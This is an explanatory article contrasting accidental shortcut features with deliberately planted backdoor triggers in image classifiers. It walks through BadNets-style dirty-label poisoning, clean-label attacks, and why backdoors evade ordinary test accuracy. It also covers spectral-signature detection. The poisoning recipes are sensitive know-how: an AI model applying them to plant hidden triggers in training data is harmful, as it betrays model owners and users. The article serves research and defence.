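# Spurious Correlations and Backdoor Triggers in Training Data: How They Differ and How to Tell Them Apart

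## Two kinds of misleading feature in training data

A spurious correlation is a statistical link in a model's training data between the right answer and a property of the input that is irrelevant to the task. A backdoor trigger is a property that an attacker deliberately plants in the training data so that the trained model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever the property appears. Both can lead a model to give answers for the wrong reason, and they can look much alike. For example, either could be a small mark in the corner of some of the images. Researchers have mostly studied them separately, and they disagree about how a trigger differs from an accidental correlation.

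### How a classifier comes to rely on a feature

Most of this research concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. To make one, engineers collect examples, attach to each a label naming its class, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. A loss function measures the mismatch on each example. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ inputs, $y_i$ its label and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, training searches for

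$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

At each step, training takes a small random batch of examples and shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on them. Examples that the model gets badly wrong affect this shift more than examples it already classifies well.

A person who labels a photograph "cow" has the animal in mind, but the training procedure receives only pixels and a label, and any property of the pixels that helps to predict the label will lower the loss. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network could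 have classified these images by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. It learned position, and its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around. A different kind of network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned the positional rule, so the outcome depends on the model as well as on the data.

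In this example, the outline of the star is a core feature, a property of the input that is relevant to the task. Position is a spurious feature because it correlates with a label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. A spurious feature is therefore a property of the dataset, but whether it is a shortcut depends on the particular model, so one model may rely on it while another trained on similar images does not.

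Whether a feature counts as spurious depends on what people want from the classifier. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting birds into landbirds and waterbirds. Waterbirds do appear against water more often in the real world, and this correlation is spurious only because the user wants a judgement about the bird. For someone who wanted to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be the core feature. Other correlations come from the way people gathered the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures and nobody signs the rest.

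A model may take the shortcut even though core features are normally available too. According to the survey, this is partly because training tends to favour whatever is easiest to learn. Noise also matters, because if the birds are often blurred or half hidden and the background is always clearly visible, the background may be the better predictor in that data.

### A watermark on horse photographs

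Researchers often call this behaviour the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by appearing to do arithmetic. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans could not count and got the right answers by reacting to small movements that the person in front of him made without realising it.

The best-known machine counterpart also involves horses. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two systems on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which classifiers have to recognise 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises an image as statistics about its small local patches and applies a linear rule to them. Over all 20 classes, the deep network had a much higher mean average precision (72.12% against 59.99%), and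 it led by almost 25 points on sheep. On horses, however, the two were nearly level, with 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

To find out why, the researchers used a technique they call layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes a classifier's score backwards through the computation, dividing it at every stage until each pixel has a share, and produces a heatmap of the pixels behind the decision. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse, but almost all of the relevance in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

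Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that about a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, which appeared distinctively on horses. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled the picture a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled that picture a horse. They report that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, although many groups had used the dataset to rank their methods.

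The deep network also relied on a shortcut, but for a different class. It needed square inputs, so the preparation step padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used it to recognise them, so the misleading feature came from the preparation step rather than the original photographs.

An artifact is any feature of a dataset, accidental or planted, that a model can use in place of core features. The copyright tag is a one-class artifact, a spurious feature found only in some correctly labelled examples of a single class. Much of the literature calls this kind of feature a Clever Hans artifact. Every tagged photograph shows a horse, so anyone checking the labels would find no errors.

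This line of work grew out of earlier concerns about dataset bias. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to guess which of twelve well-known image collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, even though most of the collections were supposed to sample the same visual world. They also trained car classifiers on one collection and tested them on others, and average precision fell from 53.4% on the training collection to 27.5% on the others. PASCAL VOC was one of the collections that transferred best, yet it still contained the horse tag. These biases are unintentional and come from photographers, web searches and careless collection. The usual aim of this research is to get a model that works outside the benchmark.

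### A patch on relabelled images

Research on backdoors began in computer security, and its founding papers date from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and receives the finished model. Their first demonstration used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, brightened a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies a wrong label. For example, a 1 with a bright corner was labelled 5. That corner is dark in every original image, so the mark could not occur by chance. They then added the altered copies to the training set and retrained an ordinary network on it.

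The planted mark is the trigger, and the class paired with it, here the 5, is the target class. The backdoor is the behaviour the network learns, which is to read ordinary digits normally but give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. With a single bright pixel as the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of marked test images. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to identify stop signs with a small sticker as speed limit signs. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector identified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

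The firm in this example controls the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studied a weaker attacker, who knows nothing about the model or the training data and can only add a few examples. Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning, and most earlier work on it had looked at attackers who wanted to make a model worse in general. Chen and colleagues wanted a face recognition system to keep working, except that it would mistake a person wearing a particular pair of glasses for someone else. Around 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 90%.

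So an attack has two aims, which Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, call effectiveness and imperceptibility. Write $\mathrm{Perf}(A \to B)$ for the performance on examples $B$ of a model that has trained on $A$. Let $S$ be the clean training set, $S_C$ the part of it that the attacker leaves alone and $P$ the poisoned examples that replace the rest. Let $\tau$ be the operation that adds the trigger and sets the label to the attacker's. For a set $S'$ of inputs that the attacker cares about, effectiveness means that

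$$\mathrm{Perf}\big(S_C \cup P \to \tau(S')\big) \ \text{is large},$$

and imperceptibility means that

$$\mathrm{Perf}\big(S_C \cup P \to S'\big) \approx \mathrm{Perf}\big(S \to S'\big).$$

The second name can be misleading because the criterion concerns the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, so even a large red square can meet it. The usual measure of effectiveness is the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to that class once the trigger is added.

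The two aims conflict little because a network can keep the two tasks largely separate. Gu and colleagues describe the ideal attack as two parallel networks, one that classifies the digit and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a second network, but poisoned training produced something similar inside the original one. In the digit experiments, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the trigger.

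In a dirty-label attack, the attacker stamps a trigger on images and gives them false labels, which a person looking at the images can spot. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples whose labels are already right, so a patch meant to signal "bird" goes onto pictures of birds. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats these as the two broad families of attack. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that simply stamping correctly labelled images was ineffective. Their backdoor worked when they first distorted the images slightly, so that the network had trouble recognising them by their core features and relied on the patch.

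In the simple version that failed, some correctly labelled images of one class carry a mark, as in the horse photographs. Adding the copyright tag could make the Fisher vector classifier label a sports car as a horse, but the patch mostly could not cause the equivalent error in the networks that Turner and colleagues attacked. A mark that appears with only one label can evidently become a strong shortcut or have little effect.

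### Why ordinary test accuracy misses both

The usual way to test a classifier is to set aside a random sample of the labelled images before training and measure accuracy on them afterwards. Because the split is random, the test images have the same quirks as the training images, in about the same proportions.

A shortcut is hard to detect when the test images contain it too. The tag also appeared on horse images in the test set, so a classifier that relied on it got those images right, which raised its benchmark score. The untagged horses did not expose the shortcut either, because many of those pictures came from show-jumping events and the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. Exposing the shortcut requires images that break the link between tag and class, such as a horse without its tag or a car with one, and the benchmark had few of these.

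A test on clean images doesn't reveal a backdoor because the images lack the trigger. No clean digit has a bright corner, so the network never uses the rule it learned about bright corners, and its score reflects only how well it reads digits. In Gu and colleagues' single-pixel attacks, the error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. A larger set of clean images would not help a customer find the backdoor, because none of them would contain the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

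This contrast assumes that the test images are clean. If an attacker poisons a pool of images before the victim randomly splits it into training and test sets, some triggered images end up in the test set with false labels. The backdoored model predicts those labels, and the predictions are scored as correct. As with the watermark, the test then fails to expose the trigger because the feature appears in the test images and raises the score.

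Lapuschkin and colleagues exposed the horse shortcut by pasting the tag onto a car. An attacker using a trigger does the same thing and can get the same result, so researchers have had to explain how shortcuts and triggers differ, and they have given four answers. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, use coloured digits to illustrate a distinction based on label conflict. Images with a trigger have core features from one class and the label of another, while images with a one-class artifact are labelled correctly. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that there is no difference in kind, because without assumptions about the data a trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature. They add that a trigger may still differ in strength, if the examples containing it each change the trained model's output more than examples of any other feature do. Gautam, Höhne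 and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, base the distinction on whether there is an adversary. Clever Hans artifacts get into the data unintentionally, while backdoor artifacts come from someone who wants the model to fail.

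## How coloured digit datasets are built

Handwritten digits are useful for comparing shortcuts with triggers because an experimenter can add a feature to them and know exactly which images carry it. Most of these experiments start from MNIST, which Gu and colleagues used for their bright-corner attack. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Its makers mixed two parts of an older American collection, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high school students. The older collection used the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing, so the training and test handwriting came from different populations.

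MNIST is also easy to classify. Gu and colleagues' baseline network read 99.5% of the digits correctly, so a large drop in accuracy after the digits are coloured is almost certainly due to the colours.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, introduced the best-known coloured version, Colored MNIST. It has two classes instead of ten, and the recipe for each image has four steps:

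1. Give the image a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the network trains on.
3. Copy the final label to get a colour code, but flip the copy with probability $p$.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

The researchers made two training sets, one with $p = 0.2$ and one with $p = 0.1$, so red goes with label 1 in 80% of cases in the first and 90% in the second. The test set has $p = 0.9$, so red usually goes with label 0, and a network that learned the colour rule will mostly be wrong.

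Over ten runs, a small network with ordinary training averaged 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, where random guessing would give 50%. The same kind of network trained on grey versions of the images averaged 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set. The first network would therefore have looked better if both had been compared only on images coloured like the training data.

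The label noise in step 2 may look like a needless complication, but it is what makes colour the better predictor. Suppose the two training sets are equally large, so that colour agrees with the final label 85% of the time on average. Shape agrees with it 75% of the time, because step 2 flips a quarter of the labels. The flips in steps 2 and 3 are independent, so 10,000 training images divide up like this:

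| | Colour agrees with the label | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape agrees with the label** | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| **Shape disagrees** | 2,125 | 375 |

A classifier that goes by colour gets 8,500 of these right, and one that goes by shape gets 7,500. Combining the two doesn't help. When colour and shape point to different labels, the odds in favour of colour are

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.25}{0.15 \times 0.75} \approx 1.9,$$

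so the best guess is always to follow the colour and ignore the shape. (The network's 87.4% is a little above the 85% that colour can give, presumably because it memorised some individual images. Its 17.1% on the test set is above the 10% that a pure colour rule would get, so it made some use of shape as well.) Without step 2, shape would predict every training label and colour would have nothing to add.

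Colour and shape predict the label equally well when their error rates are equal. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) note in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* that colour is the better predictor when its flip rate is below 25% or above 75%. Above 75%, colour is still informative, but its association with the label is reversed. A classifier that ignores colour cannot exceed 75% accuracy on average. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) replaces the images with two noisy bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour. It also considers a shape error rate of 0.1 with colour error rates of 0.2 and 0.25, which makes shape the better predictor.

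Colour is still the spurious feature because the experimenter wanted a digit classifier, just as the water was spurious for someone sorting birds. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, point out that the intended task cannot be determined from pairs of images and labels alone. Some automatic methods for removing bias learn to ignore colour here, and would still ignore it if the task were to name the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues made two training sets to supply the missing information. The link between colour and label differs between the sets, while the link between shape and label stays the same. Their method looks for features with a stable link to the label.

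Step 2 also creates label conflict, meaning that the training label differs from the one the digit indicates, in a quarter of the images. In 85% of those images, the colour matches the wrong label. Dirty-label poisoning produces the same kind of image, but in this standard benchmark for spurious correlations it occurs without an attack. Unlike in dirty-label poisoning, the conflict is no more common among red images than among green ones, so colour can't be used to identify which labels are wrong.

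Bao and colleagues extended the recipe to more classes. They split the digits into an even task and an odd task, each with five classes, and used five colours. They changed a quarter of the labels to a random wrong class, then matched the colour to the resulting label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. In the test set, the colour matches the label 10% of the time, below the 20% expected by chance.

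### Three sets from the same digits

Colored MNIST combines a skewed colour with wrong labels, so it is not ideal for telling the kinds of artifact apart. Three simpler datasets do this better. Each starts from the same 10,000 correctly labelled MNIST digits, 1,000 per class.

In the **skewed-colour set**, each class has its own main colour. Of the 1,000 zeros, 900 are blue and the other 100 are spread over the remaining nine colours, about 11 to each. The other classes follow the same pattern, so 100 blue images show a digit other than zero. All the labels are correct.

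In the **one-class set**, 180 of the zeros are blue and all other digits are white. The labels are again correct. The blue is an artifact that appears in only one class, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

In the **backdoor set**, all the zeros stay white. The experimenter takes 20 images of each of the other nine digits, colours them blue and changes their labels to zero. That also makes 180 blue images, but none shows a zero. This is a dirty-label attack with blue as the trigger and zero as the target class.

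The one-class and backdoor sets follow an illustration by Anders and colleagues, who drew the two cases side by side as blue digits among white ones. These are the counts for blue and for the label zero:

| | Skewed colour | One-class artifact | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue images | 1,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Blue images labelled zero | 900 | 180 | 180 |
| Share of blue images labelled zero | 90% | 100% | 100% |
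| Blue images whose shape agrees with the label | 1,000 of 1,000 | 180 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Images labelled zero that are not blue | 100 | 820 | 1,000 |
| All images labelled zero | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,180 |
| Images under each other label | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |

In both the one-class set and the backdoor set, every blue image is labelled zero. The class sizes differ, with 1,180 images labelled zero in the backdoor set, but this doesn't reveal the backdoor because few datasets have perfectly equal classes. A correctly labelled dataset could contain 1,180 zeros, 180 of them blue, and 980 of every other digit. Its table of colours against labels would match the backdoor set's in every cell, so no statistic computed from colour and label alone can tell the two apart.

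The digit shapes distinguish the two sets. They match the labels in all 180 blue images of the one-class set and in none of the blue images of the backdoor set. Checking this requires a source other than the training label for the true digit, such as a person who looks at the images. That takes a few minutes for 180 handwritten digits. It is harder when the classes are unfamiliar, or when the dataset has millions of images and nobody knows to look for blue.

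Unlike the other two sets, the skewed-colour set contains counterexamples. A tenth of its blue images show other digits with their correct labels, so a network that calls every blue image a zero makes 100 errors in training. The same network would make no errors on the blue images in the other two sets. A network that relied on shape alone would get every training label right in the skewed-colour and one-class sets, but would get the labels of the 180 blue images in the backdoor set wrong. The argument from label conflict starts from this difference.

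A backdoor can be present without showing up in a table of colours and labels. Gu and colleagues also ran an all-to-all attack, in which the label of each marked digit moves up by one, so a marked 3 is labelled 4. If an attacker did this with blue as the mark, using equal numbers of every digit, the blue images would be spread evenly over the ten labels. Blue would then not correlate with any label, even though every blue image would be mislabelled. Searching for features tied to one class would miss this attack, but comparing shapes with labels would find it.

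### Test sets that break the link

Testing what a network has learned from these sets requires images that break the link between colour and class. Two designs are common. To compare them, suppose a classifier labels every blue image a zero and classifies all other images correctly, and that there are 1,000 new test digits, 100 of each class.

This classifier scores 100% on white digits and on a random sample of either the one-class set or the backdoor set. A classifier that read every digit correctly would score only 98.2% on the backdoor sample, because 180 of every 10,000 labels are false.

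In a decorrelated test set, the artifact appears equally often in every class. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, added an artifact to 20% of their test images, sampled evenly across all the classes. Doing the same with blue makes 200 of the 1,000 digits blue, and 20 of those are zeros. The imaginary classifier gets the 800 white digits and the 20 blue zeros right, for a score of 82%. The score is still fairly high because most of the test images carry no artifact, so it helps to report the accuracy on the blue images separately, which is 10%.

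The other design adds the artifact to every test image and measures accuracy against the true labels, which Anders and colleagues call poisoned accuracy. The imaginary classifier labels all 1,000 blue digits as zero and scores 10%, while one that ignored colour would score 100%. For the skewed-colour set, the experimenter would have to repeat the test with each of the ten colours, since each could be a shortcut to a different class.

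Poisoned accuracy can fall even if a network has not learned that blue means zero. A network that has seen few blue digits, or none outside one class, may just be bad at reading them. For this reason Anders and colleagues also looked at which classes the networks predicted, and in one of their models the errors were not concentrated in the class that had carried the colour. The attack success rate is narrower, since it counts only images that move to the target class. The two measures agree when a network has learned a clean backdoor but can differ when the colour only confuses it.

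The reversed test set of Colored MNIST is harsher than one in which colour and label are unrelated. With two classes, a rule based only on colour would score 50% on the unrelated set, but it scores 10% on the reversed one. A score far below chance is good evidence that the network uses colour. The reversal also makes the failure look worse than it would be in most real uses of the classifier, where the link between colour and label is more likely to weaken than to reverse.

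### Patches and watermarks

Some digit datasets tie the label to a grey patch instead of a colour. Ross and colleagues (2017) introduced Decoy MNIST in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It puts a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image, and in the training data the shade of the square depends on the digit. A later variant, from *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), puts a 4-by-4-pixel square in each corner. For the digit $y$, the brightness of the squares is $255 - 25y$, so a 0 has white squares and a 9 has nearly black ones. The test images have random shades.

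This is the extreme case of the skewed-colour set, in which each class always has its own shade and every label is right. Shade and shape both predict the training labels perfectly, so neither has the advantage that colour has in Colored MNIST. The network still used the shades. Its accuracy was 98.7% when it trained without the squares and 72.5% with them. A network that relied on the squares alone would have scored about 10% on the random shades, so this one learned to use both shade and shape. According to the paper, the original accuracy is harder to recover because the variant's rule has no randomness.

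Schnake and colleagues took 5,000 MNIST images and made three versions of the dataset, each with a different watermark on every training image of a 6. The first watermark is a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, the second is a dotted line whose position varies, and the third is a small signature in the bottom right corner, which makes it the closest to the horse photographs. All the labels are correct, so the watermark is a one-class artifact, but unlike the blue in the one-class set, it covers the whole class. Its absence is therefore informative too. In the one-class set, the network can learn from 820 white zeros that a zero need not be blue, whereas here no training image of a 6 lacks the watermark. A network that learned "watermark means 6, and no watermark means something else" would misclassify both the unmarked sixes in the decorrelated test set and the marked digits from other classes.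 It would score about 74% on that set, compared with 82% for a network that misclassified only the marked digits from other classes.

The bright pixel and bright pattern of Gu and colleagues are the patch version of the backdoor set. A patch sits apart from the digit, so a heatmap of the pixels behind a decision can show that the network used the corner. Colour lies on the strokes of the digit, so a heatmap that highlights the strokes is compatible with a network that uses the shape and with one that uses only the colour. People who draw heatmaps often add up the values for the red, green and blue channels of each pixel. Anders and colleagues deliberately did not, because the difference between the channels was what mattered in their coloured digits.

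### What the experimenter controls

The main advantage of these datasets is that the experimenter can change one property of the artifact and leave the others alone. Frequency is the easiest to vary. Ye and colleagues trained 501 networks on Colored MNIST while gradually widening the gap between the colour flip rates of five training sets, from no gap to steps of 0.1. The experimenter can also vary salience, or how easily the feature stands out, from one bright pixel to the colour of the entire digit, and can choose whether the marked images are labelled correctly.

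It is easy to change two of these at once by accident. Anders and colleagues built patch versions of the one-class and backdoor datasets from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten equal classes. For the one-class case, they put a grey patch on 25% of the aeroplanes. For the backdoor, they put it on 10% of all the images and relabelled those as aeroplanes. The patched images therefore make up 2.5% of one dataset and 10% of the other, so a difference between the trained networks could come from the labels, the fourfold difference in frequency, or both. To avoid this problem, the one-class and backdoor digit datasets have exactly 180 blue images each.

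Coloured digits leave out most of what makes real artifacts difficult. Blue has a name, is either present or absent, and has no natural connection with zeros. In the five-colour version by Bao and colleagues, each colour has a separate layer of the network's input, so the network can tell the colour from which layer isn't empty. Real features overlap with the object and with each other. When Anders and colleagues searched ImageNet, a very large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they found a group of "swimming trunks" images in which the network responded to men's bare upper bodies. Bare upper bodies often do appear with swimming trunks, so calling them an artifact takes a judgement about the task. Real artifacts also aren't confined to one class. A watermark that they found on pictures of cartons also appeared elsewhere in the collection.

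Building a decorrelated test set is also harder for photographs than for digits, where it takes a line or two of code. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, to train networks to tell old faces from young ones. In the training images, most of the old faces were men and most of the young ones were women. They tested the networks on images balanced across age and gender, which they could do only because every face was already labelled with both. Nobody could have built a balanced test set for the copyright tag before someone noticed the tag.

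Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested repairs for shortcuts on digits and on images of skin lesions and plants. The repairs need an annotation of the irrelevant pixels in each image and penalise the network for being sensitive to them. On Decoy MNIST, accuracy on the group of images the network handled worst was 22.4% with ordinary training and 94.7% with their strongest method. With the same method, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.7% to 71.5% on skin lesions and from 52.5% to 82.3% on plants. So the shortcut did more damage on the digits, and the repair worked better there. Part of the gap probably has nothing to do with shortcuts, because skin lesions are harder to classify than digits. The corners of a digit image are also trivial to annotate, whereas Ghitu and colleagues describe the lesion data as noisy and only partly annotated.

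## The view that conflicting labels make the difference

Anders and colleagues distinguish a trigger from a one-class artifact by whether the rest of the image supports the label. The copyright tag on the horse photographs appeared with a horse, so a classifier could have labelled every tagged picture correctly without using the tag. Any one-class artifact likewise appears beside core features that already support the label, so a model could ignore it and do just as well in training. A dirty-label trigger, by contrast, appears in an image whose core features point to some other class. Only the trigger supports the training label, so it has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Anders and colleagues conclude that a backdoor makes a model override valid features, while a one-class artifact has a much weaker influence.

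The claim that a trigger uniquely identifies its target class can mean two things. One is that the feature occurs with no other label. In that sense, blue identifies zero in both the one-class set and the backdoor set of digits, since all 180 blue images in each are labeled zero. The other is that the feature is the only evidence for the label in a given image. In that sense, blue identifies zero only in the backdoor set, where the blue images show the digits 1 to 9. In the one-class set, every blue digit is also shaped like a zero.

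A network needs more than shape to fit every label only under the second meaning. In the one-class set, shape already fits every label, so the colour rule is optional. In the backdoor set, a network can fit the 180 blue images only by using the colour or by memorising them one at a time, and one colour rule is much simpler than 180 separate exceptions.

### How hard a wrong label pulls

A small logistic model puts numbers on this argument. The model only decides whether a digit is a zero. It takes the evidence from the digit's shape, $s$, adds a colour weight $w$ if the digit is blue, and turns the total into a probability:

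$$p(\text{zero}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s + wc)}},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a blue digit and 0 for a white one. The total is in log-odds, so 0 means even chances and 4 means odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of zero.

When the model trains on a blue image with the label zero, using the standard log-loss, each step raises $w$ in proportion to $1 - p$. This is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer, and it measures how hard the image pulls on the colour weight. Suppose the model can already read digits, so that shape is worth 4 units of log-odds, and that $w$ starts at zero. The pull then depends on what the blue image shows:

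| Blue image with the label zero | Evidence from shape | Probability of zero | Pull on the colour weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear zero (one-class set) | +4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| A zero that the model can barely read | +1 | 73.1% | 0.269 |
| A digit whose shape tells the model nothing | 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| Another digit with a changed label (backdoor set) | −4 | 1.8% | 0.982 |

An image whose shape conflicts with its label produces a gradient on the colour weight about 55 times larger than that of an image whose shape agrees. It also needs a much larger colour weight. To label a blue 3 as zero with 98% confidence, the model needs a total score of +4. The shape contributes −4, so the colour weight has to reach 8. A blue zero gets to 98% with a colour weight of 0.

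The gap widens as training goes on, because the pull from a correctly labelled image shrinks further as the colour weight grows. At test time, a blue 3 turns into a zero once $w$ exceeds 4. If $w$ rises at a rate equal to the pull, the time it takes to get there is

$$T_{\text{conflict}} = \int_0^4 \big(1 + e^{w-4}\big)\,dw \approx 5, \qquad T_{\text{agree}} = \int_0^4 \big(1 + e^{w+4}\big)\,dw \approx 2{,}930.$$

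So the one-class artifact needs almost 600 times as much training as the trigger to have the same effect. It would eventually have that effect, because all the blue images in the one-class set have the same label and nothing pushes the weight back down. In the skewed-colour set, 900 blue zeros push the weight up and 100 blue images of other digits push it down. The two cancel when $w$ is about 1.1, which is too small to change how the model classifies a clear digit.

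This model supports the label-conflict view, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that the shape evidence was already worth 4 units before the colour weight began to change.

### Looking for the marked images inside the network

Anders and colleagues tested their view on their two patched versions of CIFAR-10, which have the grey patch on correctly labelled aeroplanes in one case and on relabelled images in the other. They wanted to know whether the patched images would stand out inside a network that had trained on them. For this they used a method that Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. It works as follows:

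1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the images with one label, run them through the network and record the activity of one of its later layers. This turns each image $x_i$ into a list of numbers, its representation $R(x_i)$.
3. Average these representations to get $\hat{R}$, and subtract the average from each of them.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the results vary most.
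5. Give each image an outlier score, which is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2.$$

6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, discard the highest-scoring images under each, and train a new network on the rest.

The number to discard is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.

The method relies on label conflict. In the backdoor set of digits, the images labeled zero fall into two groups: 1,000 real zeros and 180 blue images of other digits. If the network represents the groups differently, the gap between them adds variation along the line that joins them. When the gap is large enough, this line is the direction of greatest variation, which step 4 finds. The average lies close to the larger group, so the images in the smaller group get the high scores.

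Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smaller group's share of the class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of the clean and the poisoned group, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The scores then separate the groups, up to a small error, if

$$\varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

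For 180 blue images out of 1,180, the squared gap has to be at least 39 times $\sigma^2$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the raw pixels fell far short of separating the groups, but the network's representations did separate them. Their explanation is that training amplifies any signal that helps to predict the label, and a trigger predicts it very well. They added 250 or 500 relabelled images to a class of 5,000, and one round of removal usually left fewer than ten of them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code.

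Anders and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the scores picked out the patched images. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patched image scores higher than a randomly chosen unpatched one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor and barely above 0.5 for the one-class artifact. They attribute this to the images' content, since a patched aeroplane still fits in with its class, while a patched frog labelled "aeroplane" doesn't.

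However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of label conflict, because the number of patched images and their share of the class also differed. The trigger was on about 5,000 images and the one-class artifact on 1,250. If the 5,000 were sampled evenly from all ten classes, 500 were already aeroplanes and 4,500 came from other classes, so patched images made up about 53% of everything labelled "aeroplane". The proof doesn't cover a share that high. Above one half, the average lies closer to the patched group, so the clean aeroplanes should look like outliers. The theory therefore doesn't predict the perfect AUC.

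The scores are also hard to interpret because, as Anders and colleagues point out, the method finds odd images within a class and does not detect the artifact itself. A low AUC could mean that the network used the patch but represented the patched aeroplanes much like the others, or that it never learned to use the patch. We can't tell which from the networks' accuracy on clean images (49.1% with the one-class artifact and 46.6% with the backdoor). An earlier experiment makes the second explanation plausible. Turner and colleagues also put a small corner patch on 1,250 correctly labelled images of a single CIFAR-10 class, and repeated this for each of the ten classes. Adding the patch to test images from other classes moved more than half of them into the target class in only one of the ten cases.

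### Coloured digits without any wrong labels

A second experiment by Anders and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the label-conflict view. They made ten versions of MNIST, one for each digit. In each version, every image of the chosen digit had a 20% chance of being given that digit's own colour, and all other images stayed white. All labels were correct, so these were one-class artifacts like the blue in the one-class set. They trained one small convolutional network on each version and measured its poisoned accuracy, with every digit in the artifact colour.

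The networks classified 98% to 99% of ordinary white digits correctly, but all ten did worse on coloured digits. Accuracy fell below 30% for the five networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s or 9s, which mostly gave the label that had gone with the colour in training. The network trained with coloured 8s also tended to give that label. The networks trained with coloured 2s or 4s seem to have learned little or no association between the colour and the class, although they still made more errors on coloured digits.

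Networks can also learn to depend on a redundant colour. No image in these datasets required the colour rule, and the shapes were easy to read, so under the logistic model the colour should have had almost no influence. Yet half of the networks relied on it so heavily that they misread most coloured digits. The experiment doesn't show why the other half did not. The digit, the colour or the random starting point could each be responsible, because each digit had a different colour and Anders and colleagues trained only one network per version.

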